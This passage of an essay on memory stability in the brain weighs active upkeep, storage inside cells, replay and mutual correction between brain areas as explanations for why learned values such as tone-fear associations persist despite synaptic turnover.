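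Preserved relations between population activity patterns seem to be a good explanation for stable learned value, because the tones kept their order in the population response while many individual neurons changed. But an unchanged readout can fail even when these relations survive, so something must also determine which end of the gradient means danger.

Mice kept avoiding a smell that had been paired with a shock, even though the relations between odor codes in the piriform cortex change over weeks. That may count against this account for odors, but the avoidance may not have depended on the piriform cortex.

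**Active upkeep** can keep random errors from building up even if the correction is weak, so the brain would not need any component to last. This explains how a disposition could outlive much of the circuit that first produced it. The upkeep hypothesis predicts that a memory will fade if researchers block synaptic plasticity for several weeks while ordinary turnover continues. If the mice still distinguished the tones as well as untreated mice, upkeep by plasticity would be unnecessary, at least over that period. A drug that also stopped turnover would not provide a fair test.

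**Storage inside cells.** In *Here's Why Most Neuroscientists Are Wrong About the Brain* (Nautilus, 2015), Rutgers cognitive neuroscientist C. R. Gallistel rejects the assumption that synapses store memories. He argues that brains store facts such as distances, directions and durations, which are in effect numbers, and that neuroscientists have no good explanation of how a changed pattern of synapses could store a number. Molecules inside a neuron could do so by acting as tiny switches, like those in a computer's memory. If memories are stored in these molecules, synaptic turnover could disrupt the brain's access to them but would not erase them.

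Gallistel's main experimental evidence comes from Lund University, where researchers studied Purkinje cells, the large neurons of the cerebellum. They stimulated one input to a cell and then, after a fixed delay, another. The cell learned the delay, and Gallistel concludes in his Nautilus essay that the memory of it was stored inside the cell and not in its synaptic inputs. In further supporting work described in Discover, Chen, Cai and colleagues eliminated the extra synapses thought to hold a memory, but a reminder could still bring the memory back. They concluded that stable synapses do not store long-term memories.

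The argument about numbers is less persuasive than the experiments. Synapses can represent a number, such as an interval of 300 milliseconds, if different neurons fire at different delays after a cue and learning strengthens the output of those that fire at the right delay. The Purkinje result is harder to explain this way if the memory really lies inside a single cell, but remembering one interval is much simpler than knowing which of many sounds is dangerous. A reminder might speed up relearning from weak traces in the remaining synapses. Molecules inside cells turn over too, so if they store memories, the cell still needs a way to copy or repair the information.

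A fair test of whether memories are stored inside cells would scramble the learned connections while leaving the neurons alive, and then let new connections form. Storage inside cells would look unlikely if the animal needed as much training as it did the first time and no reminder helped. It would look more likely if the animal quickly recovered details that a reminder did not supply.

### What active upkeep needs

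Maintaining a disposition requires an error signal that shows when it has changed. In the simulation by Gallinaro and colleagues, this signal is the gap between a neuron's firing rate and its target rate. Correcting the gap keeps the neuron's total number of connections steady, but the neuron can reach its target whether few or many of those connections are with other neurons in the group that stores the memory. Random rewiring can therefore weaken the memory without producing an error. Forgetting is much slower than learning in this model, but the correction does not prevent it.

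Regular use helps by reactivating the group. In the simulation, a cue's group of neurons became more densely connected after each recall. But when the cue appeared without the outcome it predicted, the connections between the cue's group and the outcome's group weakened slightly. Practice can thus preserve the memory of a cue while the value attached to it fades.

The brain might also practice without acting, by replaying earlier activity during rest. *Offline orbitofrontal cortex reactivation depends on recency of place-reward changes* found such replay in the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps track value. Replay was stronger after a reward had moved than when rewards stayed in place, and stronger replay was associated with larger overnight changes in performance. This suggests that replay mainly helps update memories. It could also maintain unchanged memories, but showing this would require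 blocking replay while rewards stayed in place and finding that performance declined.

An error signal also needs a reference that does not drift along with what it corrects. Rule and O'Leary's self-healing codes lasted longest with an internal model whose connections never changed. The outside world can serve as a reference when actions have consequences, since a mouse that forgets which tone is dangerous will be shocked again. But Normandin's mice heard the shock tone nine times in the three tests without being shocked, so they should have learned from the outcomes that it was harmless. Their fear must have persisted because whatever stored it changed little, or because the brain corrected that store against some internal reference.

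Different brain areas could act as references for one another. Suppose two areas each store a number for how dangerous a tone is, *a* and *b*, and each moves part of the way toward the other:

Δa = −k(a − b)

Δb = −k(b − a).

The two changes add up to zero, so the correction removes disagreement but never alters the average. If both areas start at 10 and random change moves the first to 8, they will settle at 9. They then agree, so the error signal is zero, but both are wrong by 1. If a shared cause had moved both to 8, there would have been no disagreement to detect.

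More areas slow this loss but do not stop it. If *n* areas correct one another and each changes independently by a typical amount σ per day, the typical error of their average after *t* days is

σ√(t/n).

If four areas change independently, the same error takes four times as long to build up as with one. Extra areas give less protection if they change together, and none if they change identically. This may matter in practice, because Peters and colleagues found that four areas of mouse cortex tended to drift by unusually large or small amounts in the same sessions. Their experiment did not show whether the areas also shared errors about anything the mice had learned.

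For the same reason, a person may be unable to detect a slow change in their values by introspection. If the standards they use to judge a value have shifted along with it, the value will still seem right. Old letters, written commitments and friends' memories can reveal the change because they did not shift in the same way.

Researchers could look for this blind spot in animals by altering how strongly one area responds to a feared tone, and then altering several connected areas in the same direction. If the areas rely only on one another for correction, the change to a single area should shrink as the others correct it, while the shared change should persist. If both changes disappeared without new shocks, the brain would have to be using a reference outside the altered areas.
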